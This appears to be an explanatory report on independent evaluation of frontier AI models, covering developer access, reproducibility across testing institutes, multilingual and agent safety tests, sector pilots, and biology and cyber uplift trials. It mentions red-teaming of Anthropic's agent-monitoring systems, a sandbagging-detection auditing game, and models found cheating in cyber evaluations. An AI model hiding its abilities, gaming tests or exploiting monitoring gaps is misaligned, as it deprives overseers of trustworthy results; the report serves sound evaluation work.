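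OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but finds that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027 but have not yet agreed the details.

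The publication terms limit Transluce more than the short visit does. Transluce must accept redactions and may not publish any results about internal-only models, although some of the worst risks may arise during internal use. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company, so board members can learn about problems in unreleased models that Transluce may not disclose to the public.

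In return, Transluce won the right to report what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. OpenAI still decides whether to grant that access. Apollo Research may also explain the limits of its work in public. These disclosures at least let readers tell whether a result has a large gap. Working at a developer's office may also make evaluators less independent, and the right to describe the limits of their work only partly protects against that.

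### What METR could and could not establish

METR's 2026 pilot study gives the best idea so far of what evaluators can learn with access inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study in February and March, which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR was also able to state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

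METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. These weaknesses were in the systems around the model, so an outsider with only API access or a copy of Claude's weights could not have found them. Because the employee tested only part of those systems, the work could not show that the rest was secure.

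In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. The evidence was mostly documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With this material, METR could check whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence. It had much less opportunity to find evidence that Anthropic had not thought to provide, and the employee-like access of October should help with that.

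METR used deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which studied how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers.

METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

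To study the pace of research at Anthropic, METR needed to learn from the company's internal data and its staff's experience, which it could do only with Anthropic's cooperation. A copy of the weights would have helped little. If the internal evidence has to stay secret, Anthropic could let a second evaluator analyse it under the same confidentiality rules, without first seeing METR's conclusions, and let both publish their assessments.

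## Would another team get the same result?

Another team might have interpreted Anthropic's internal evidence differently than METR did. Measurement laboratories routinely face this problem, because a court or regulator may have to rely on whichever laboratory did the test.

A laboratory that measures nitrate in drinking water first calibrates its instrument by measuring solutions with a known nitrate content and correcting the readings to match. Staff then check the whole process on a reference material, a bottled sample with a certified nitrate content. A written procedure specifies details such as how to store and filter the water. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory's competence, usually against ISO 17025. In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser sends the same water to, say, 20 laboratories and keeps the expected value secret until all have reported their results. A laboratory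 whose result is far from the others has to find out why.

Evaluators of AI models can copy most of this, but they have no proper reference material. Nobody can prepare a model with a certified hacking ability of 60%, so ten institutes could agree on a score and all be wrong because they used the same faulty answer key. The nearest substitute is a model that has been deliberately given a particular behaviour. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team trains some models to hide their abilities and another team tries to identify them, so the correct answers are known. This is a good way to check a detection method, although a model that learned to sandbag without being deliberately trained to do so might be harder to catch.

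### How far apart can two teams be?

The international standard ISO 5725 splits the disagreement between laboratories into two parts:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose several teams give the same model the same test. Each team's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the teams' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. The total variance is 2² + 5² = 29, so the total standard deviation is about 5.4 points.

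If the scores follow a normal distribution, two runs by the same team will differ by more than 5.5 points about once in 20 times. For two runs by different teams, that threshold rises to about 15 points. A team that only repeats its own test would therefore greatly underestimate how much another team's result might differ.

Averaging 100 runs by one team would nearly eliminate the 2-point standard deviation between runs but would not reduce the 5-point standard deviation between teams. The average of four runs, each by a different team, has a standard deviation of only 2.7 points. An evaluator who can afford more runs should often pay another team to do some of them.

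### What changes between runs

In a field trial of weeding robots, rain softens the soil from one day to the next, blades wear down, and some operators drive faster than others. Testers cannot control the weather, but they can run two machines on neighbouring strips on the same morning so that it affects both. Conditions can also change between software tests, and evaluators cannot control all of them.

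| What can change | Who can keep it the same |
|---|---|
| The model's random choice of words | Nobody completely, but the evaluator can average over many runs |
| Prompts, scaffold and tools | The evaluator |
| Token budget | The evaluator, up to the developer's limit |
| The grader | The evaluator, unless the grader is a model on another company's servers |
| The model version | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights |
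| The servers and software that run the model | The developer or hosting company, or an evaluator who runs the weights itself |
| Whether an old version is still available | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights |

Evaluators can reduce randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its July 2026 guidance that answers still vary at this setting, for instance because the provider processes requests in batches. Rounding can differ slightly between batches, which is enough to change the next word when two words are almost equally likely.

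The guidance also warns that two companies can offer the same model with materially different abilities. One might store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or accept only shorter inputs. A faulty configuration can also weaken a model. The network recommends a small trial run first, to see whether the scores roughly match those published by the developer or others. This would catch a badly broken set-up, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match is no longer providing an independent check.

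An evaluator can check for unannounced updates by giving the model the same tasks every month, but small changes are hard to detect. If the score is about 60%, a 3-point drop between two separate samples is statistically significant only if each sample has around 2,000 independent tasks. Reusing the same tasks reduces that number because differences in difficulty cancel out. Access to next-word probabilities would help much more, since an unchanged model should give nearly the same probabilities each time.

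Even a known change of version can be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these 20 attempts are not enough to establish that.

### How wide is the interval?

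Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, a score of 60%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±7 points.

Test writers often produce tasks in families, such as ten versions of the same break-in with different passwords and file names. As with the 3/*n* rule, versions that a model tends to solve or fail together provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. The within-family correlation measures this tendency, from 0 if the versions are independent to 1 if the model always solves all of them or none.

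If 200 tasks come in 20 families of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, statisticians divide the number of tasks by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 tasks then provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±13 points. A model that seemed to solve at least 53% of such tasks may really solve 47%.

Writing more versions hardly helps. Even with unlimited versions in each of the 20 families, the test would be no more precise than one with 67 independent tasks, and the interval would stay near ±12 points. To get back to ±7 points with ten tasks per family, the test would need 74 families.

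Elicitation makes the problem worse, because an evaluator who improves a prompt by trying it on the test tasks may end up with one that suits only those tasks. Another team with new tasks will then get a lower score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score, which gives an interval of ±12 to ±15 points even if the tasks are independent. The network adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with a large test can use a smaller share of it for tuning.

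NIST AI 800-3 proposes a more refined calculation using generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate both how hard each question is and how able each AI model is, and can treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. NIST applied this method to 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks and found that in many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. But no statistical method can reveal differences between teams unless several teams test the same AI model.

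### Three institutes and one open model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes tested this with Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise, which was a pilot for the network. The institutes chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about their methods rather than about Llama.

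One benchmark consists of school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long the model could reason before it was cut off. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three scores fell from about 3.4 points to 0.9.

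This is encouraging, because most of the disagreement had ordinary causes that the teams could fix. However, the teams knew each other's results when they looked for errors, so their agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than blind agreement would have been. In a comparison of water laboratories, nobody may correct a result after seeing the others. The institutes suggested registering their methods in advance next time.

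The three institutes' other shared benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The British institute measured 73.3 ± 0.4, Singapore 77.5 and the American institute 82.7 ± 0.3. The American institute had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving detailed instructions, while the others gave basic ones. The gap between the British and American scores is more than 20 times either stated error, which shows how misleading a narrow interval can be when it covers only one team's way of running the test. The gap does not measure how well the institutes would agree under a common procedure, because they varied the prompts deliberately.

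### Ten languages and two graders

The network's next exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering topics such as privacy, crime and attempts to bypass a model's instructions. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups.

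Repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough for the institutes to analyse a single run. Grading was a bigger problem. Another language model judged each answer, and the people who checked its judgements disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

In Japan's detailed results, people judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, while the automatic grader flagged only 41 of those 81 and no others. A team using human graders would report that 20% of the answers were unacceptable, while a team using the automatic grader would report 10% for the same text. Repeating the automatic grading would probably give 10% again, so the result would be repeatable but wrong. The people could also see the automatic grades while they worked, which may have made them agree with the grader more often.

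Human graders also disagreed with one another. In one case, the model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator found the answer detailed enough to act on. A written procedure for testing copyright violations has to state which country's law applies. The Canadian team noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a violation in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

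Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends settling the grading criteria in advance and running joint tests on common infrastructure. Common software would have prevented the trouble with the maths scores. But a bug in that software could affect every team's results and make their agreement look more impressive than it is. In a careful exercise, most teams would use the common software and at least one would write its own from the instructions.

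### Agents with tools

The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one of its two parts, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. This time the organisers did not show the automatic grades to the human annotators. One automatic grader disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. These rates are higher than in the earlier exercise, although the tasks and models were also different.

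Some of the difficulty came from judging a sequence of actions. An agent might begin a harmful task and then stop to ask a question. People generally counted this as a failure, while an automatic grader sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. Translation also added noise. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and this fault in the test might look like a weakness in the model.

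AISI led the cybersecurity part, working with the EU's AI Office and the Australian institute. The three tested two open models on 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each exercise. They began with the same settings, and then each varied different ones. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 exercises in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt could have either succeeded or failed on more than half of them. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so running ten added little.

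Most of the other settings mattered less than expected. Removing a tool or adding instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect, and a higher temperature clearly hurt only one of the models. But Seah and colleagues' statistical model has no term for the institute that ran the test, so it can estimate the effect of temperature but not the between-laboratory variance in the ISO formula, which an interlaboratory comparison is normally meant to measure.

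The finding that both models stopped benefiting from more text before they reached one million tokens is already dated. AISI has since found that raising compute limits changes how capable newer agents appear and how fast the frontier seems to be moving. A procedure that fixed the budget at one million tokens because of the earlier exercise would be easy to reproduce but would underestimate those agents. Evaluators need to check regularly that their methods still suit the models, whereas water laboratories can use the same method for decades.

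Pairs of institutes also work together. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents can finish common office and customer-service tasks without leaking data.

In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so the 95% interval for its success rate on that network is roughly 0.3% to 45%. It also scored 32% on 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Because all 41 tasks concern V8, they may resemble a single large family of tasks, and the score may not apply to other programs. CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider interval than other models' because that score came from this one benchmark.

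The two institutes published joint results rather than separate ones, so the assessment does not show whether they would have agreed independently. Kimi K3 would be a good model for testing this, because Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights and AISI planned to test the model more fully once it did. Each institute could then run an identical copy without seeing the other's scores.

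### From principles to procedures

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, following a meeting in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Several bear directly on reproducibility:

- Evaluators should state their objective before they begin.
- They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test and the analysis.
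- They should include estimates of uncertainty.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are tight.

CAISI (2026) called the consensus preliminary, and its eight points are far less specific than a laboratory procedure. Two teams could follow all of them and still extract a model's answers to a maths test in different ways. The points also call only for tests to be repeatable "in principle".

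The network's July guidance is closer to a procedure. It tells evaluators to number each version of a test, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. With these records, the three institutes could probably have traced the differences in their maths scores much faster. The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of models answering questions, and largely leaves agents to other documents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention next.

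NIST has also written guidance, a draft called AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and the network built its own guidance on it. Both documents are voluntary, and neither provides the kind of assurance a water laboratory offers, which comes from visits by an accreditation body and regular comparisons that the laboratory can fail.

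### Repeating a secret test

A test is easiest for other teams to repeat when everything about it is public, but some tasks have to stay secret. Canada's AI safety institute favours openness by default but would withhold sensitive details such as test data on biological or chemical hazards and effective ways of bypassing safeguards, according to UK AISI. Withholding such details is reasonable, but it often means that the fewest people can check the results with the gravest consequences.

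Repeating a test can also expose its hidden tasks. If five teams send the same tasks to a developer's servers, the developer has five chances to record them. NIST's AITE programme does not share its data with other testers, so nobody outside NIST can run the whole test. If a testbed withholds its results, other teams cannot tell whether they have reproduced them.

A developer could keep a frozen copy of every model that outsiders have tested, along with the software that ran it, and restore access on request. Evaluators could then repeat a test after a model is withdrawn and check whether a changed score comes from the model or from the test. Storing the files is cheap, but running a large old model takes expensive computers, and a copy without safeguards would need protection for as long as it exists. A promise to keep each version for two or three years, and longer if it influenced a major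 decision, would cover most disputes. Retesting an archived version can show whether the original result was right, but not how the current version behaves.

If the first team shares its logs, a second team can grade the same answers again without running the model. This separates disagreement about grading from differences in the model's behaviour, and it costs far less than a new test. It can also expose false successes, such as tasks the model passed by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI tools that help find it. Two teams that treat cheating differently will publish different scores. But logs record only what happened with one scaffold and budget. They can also contain working attack code, so evaluators may have to restrict who sees them.

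The owner of a secret test could give it to a second trusted institute with suitable security. That institute would run the test from the written instructions, without seeing the first score, and the two would publish both results or at least the difference between them. The British and American institutes are obvious candidates, since they agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

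This is the best remedy for dangerous tasks, because it checks the whole process while adding only one organisation that knows the secret. It would probably have caught the setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy, provided that the second team built the test network itself instead of copying the first team's files. Two laboratories can reveal a large disagreement, but they are too few to estimate reliably how much laboratories usually differ. To estimate that, the network's ten members could all run a harmless test on the same open model, submit their scores before seeing anyone else's, and calculate the between-laboratory variance. They could then include that variance in the intervals they publish for similar tests that have to stay secret.

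No one can repeat every evaluation. The French institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, tells evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. Those questions can also help them choose what to repeat. If a developer would release its model at any score below 50%, a result of 20 ± 7 points probably doesn't need a second laboratory unless the test itself is in doubt, but a result of 47 ± 7 points does, because its range includes 50%.

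## What happened when general-purpose models were tested in particular sectors?

A hospital that wants to buy a note-taking tool knows which decision its test has to inform and roughly how many errors it would accept, but an evaluator of the model inside that tool usually knows neither. Since 2024, public bodies and companies have run several trials that combined sector testing with model testing. Some tested products that contain a language model, while others tested the model itself in a sector's setting, such as a biology laboratory or an industrial network.

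### Seventeen products in Singapore

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the participants came from Singapore and eight other places.

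The pilot had stricter entry rules than the TEFs. Each product had to be in use or about to go into use. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or used the product. The tester also had to test the whole product technically, not just the model or the paperwork, so LNE's review of Median's documents would not have qualified.

AI Verify Foundation regards tests of the model alone as necessary but not sufficient, and gives two reasons for testing the whole product. First, the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal help desk. Second, a product also draws on databases and other software, each of which adds a way for it to fail.

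Testers have to build much of what such a test needs. Singapore AISI, which refers evaluators to the pilot for practical examples, starts with the test cases. Testing a tool that writes medical notes requires realistic summaries of consultations, because multiple-choice questions would not test note-writing. Most testers have too few real cases, so they write variations of a small set, ask experts whether the variations are plausible, and compare them with records of real use. Because these cases are related, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Testers also need software that connects to the product, and simulated versions of the tools the product uses, so that a test does not send a real email or change a real booking.

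Grading the answers is harder still. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the pilot's organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Experts are slow, so testers often use a second language model as a grader. Singapore AISI warns that such a grader can give different results from one run to the next and can share the biases of the product it is grading. In the international exercise on agents, automatic grades differed from human grades on as many as 41% of the tasks in some languages. A tester can measure this disagreement by asking experts to grade a random sample of the same answers. This takes a few days of a nurse's or a lawyer's time, but without it the error rate is hard to interpret.

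Singapore AISI also suggests two ways to set a pass mark when no standard exists. The tester can list failures that nobody would accept, such as revealing another patient's record, and repeat the test until none remain. For everything else, the tester can compare the product with its previous version or with the people who do the job now. Frontier evaluators could use these comparisons for ordinary errors. They work less well for dangerous abilities, since matching a human expert may be what the evaluator is worried about.

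The pilot produced findings about products, and finding out whether the model was at fault takes extra work. Suppose a note-taking tool leaves out a patient's allergy. The search through the records may have missed it, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have received it but left it out. If the tester gives the model the correct passage directly and the allergy is still missing, the fault is probably in the model, and other products that use the same model may share it. Without this step, neither the developer nor the next hospital learns much from a product test.

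The results of the 17 tests do not give an overall score for any model. Singapore AISI acknowledges that tests designed for different uses are hard to compare. Several of the products might have used the same model, but with different instructions, documents and pass marks.

After the pilot, its organisers consulted on a Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covered at that stage: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to deliberate attacks. These are mostly ways a product can fail its owner or users. They leave out how much the model could help a skilled criminal who uses it through another product. The foundation also planned to keep pairing deployers with testers, and the pilot now has a successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

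The products in the pilot used models from early 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Product owners who kept the test cases can rerun them after each change of model at a fraction of the original cost, which may be the pilot's most lasting benefit to participants.

### Two British schemes

In Britain, two sector regulators follow such trials closely. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, in 2024. Its pilot included five products. In one, from Philips, a language model drafts the conclusion of a radiology report. Another, SmartGuideline, uses national guidelines to answer clinicians' questions.

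A radiologist can check the Philips tool by comparing its conclusion with the findings in the body of the report. But two radiologists would not write identical conclusions, so the manufacturer and the regulator have to decide which differences matter. Omitting a tumour matters, for example, but omitting a harmless cyst may not. A sector regulator can contribute this kind of judgement, which a general evaluator usually cannot.

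The Financial Conduct Authority started AI Live Testing in 2025 for firms that are close to using an AI product with real customers. The first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined that December. Testing with real customers reveals problems that prepared cases do not, such as a customer misunderstanding a correct answer about a loan. But a bank cannot expose its customers to harm to find out how badly its assistant might behave, so the worst cases still have to be tested elsewhere.

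Both schemes look at a product with a stated purpose, so neither asks how people might misuse the underlying model elsewhere.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best-known trial in a physical setting did address misuse. Developers and governments worry that a model might guide an untrained person through the work needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested this with harmless stand-in tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

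The organisers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no language models. The other, of 77, could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use language models.

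Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks on five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

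The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The main result showed no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models had no effect.

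The other measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers tracked, more people with models reached the step than people without. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

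The study also recorded participants' behavior and opinions, which a test of the model alone would have missed. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though one of struggling cells might have helped a model find the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

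### The same subject on paper

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models were largely of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

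The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

| Measure | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Average score, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| People who succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| People who completed the three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

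On both written tests in the table, novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time.

One of the eight written tests, a long virology task, showed no benefit from using models. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part, which was finding it. If so, the models helped on the other tests mainly by finding and sorting information, and uplift will look smaller wherever the comparison group already has good sources.

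Comparing the factors in the two studies directly can also mislead, because the largest possible factor depends on how well people do without a model. More than half of the people without models grew their cells successfully, so even perfect help could have multiplied that success rate by at most 1.8. On a written test where novices score 5% without a model, the factor could be as high as 20.

The two studies probably also disagree because a person has to carry out the model's instructions in a laboratory, and that person may not understand them. On many of the written tests, models did better alone than novices did with a model's help. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions.

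Developers had already acted on evidence from written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials and lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The laboratory trial does not show that this decision was a mistake. Anthropic had to decide before release, and the earlier laboratory trials had only eight or ten participants. Overly strict safeguards are also easier to undo than the harm from a misused model.

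### Bad advice or unsteady hands?

A common explanation of the laboratory result is that biology depends on skills that people learn only by doing, such as recognising healthy cells. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, attributes the result partly to the models. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

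A later analysis looked at a planning step that people could complete entirely at a computer. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials for one of the tasks, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many ordered several items, some right and some wrong. According to the notebooks, only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the first count.

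The 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, who would then have done worse at the hands-on work even with a good plan. The correction still matters because a model that gives wrong advice can improve within months, whereas a person needs practice to get better with a pipette. It also shows the value of keeping full records in a realistic trial, since a second team was able to regrade the step a year later without recruiting anyone.

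The models have improved since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio has also tested an unreleased model that outscored every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. Scores this high can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many written biology tasks have stopped being informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the most difficult ones.

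According to *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), frontier models can handle many separate operations in planning DNA work but do not yet reliably combine them into a complete, workable plan. A failed plan usually looks finished and well argued, and only someone who already knows the subject can see the mistake. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because tests based on tidy figures from published papers may miss failed experiments and unclear images. Written tests are thus becoming more like laboratory work, but they still don't involve a person doing that work.

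Automation could remove the need for a person in some of the work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the control programs for a laboratory robot, which then carried out a routine DNA-assembly procedure. All three runs succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. In the simulated test it did not always check its own work, while in the laboratory people kept showing it the error messages until the program ran. Realistic use included this help and so raised the model's score, although testers often assume that a realistic setting lowers it, as it seems to have done with the novices.

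### Four new models in eight weeks

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Written tests can cost as much, with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology test. According to one of the trial's organisers, the shortage of people who could organise such a study was a bigger obstacle than money (METR, 2026). Four organisers worked on the trial for more than a year.

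Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, and the organisers gave participants access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The result therefore applies to a changing set of models from the summer of 2025. A water laboratory would reject a sample that changed during measurement, but freezing the models would have made the trial less like real use.

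METR's post proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with written tests for each new model in between. The trials would show whether scores on the written tests still predict laboratory results. Once the participants are in place, adding another model to a trial costs relatively little. The plan works only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after a trial finds large uplift, so it does not suit models with published weights.

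The trial also covered only one threat, a beginner working alone. An experienced team using a model to design something new may gain much more or much less, and METR's author expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and nobody can define success in advance for a problem with no known answer.

A trial with an unclear main result can still change people's minds. Before seeing the result, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the people without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also said they would associate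 a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Evaluators rarely know before a trial how experts and forecasters would interpret a given result, and asking them costs very little compared with the trial.

### A simulated industrial plant

Letting a model attack a working power station would be too dangerous, so AISI uses simulations. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, as a seven-step attack. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but a newer version became the first model to do so. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its success rate of about 7% to 65%.

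The April failure shows that a test's sector label can mislead. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test barely measured its ability with industrial equipment. AISI could run the industrial part of a range on its own as well as the full attack, much as the ROSE Challenge tested weeding separately from plant detection.

Even a complete success leaves many of a plant manager's questions unanswered. AISI's ranges had no active defenders at the time, whereas operators in a real plant might notice a problem and intervene.

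Models have improved too fast for the tests to measure them well. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a separate set of short hacking tasks, which AISI uses to estimate the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, solving nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI had to limit the models' computing budget to get a usable estimate.

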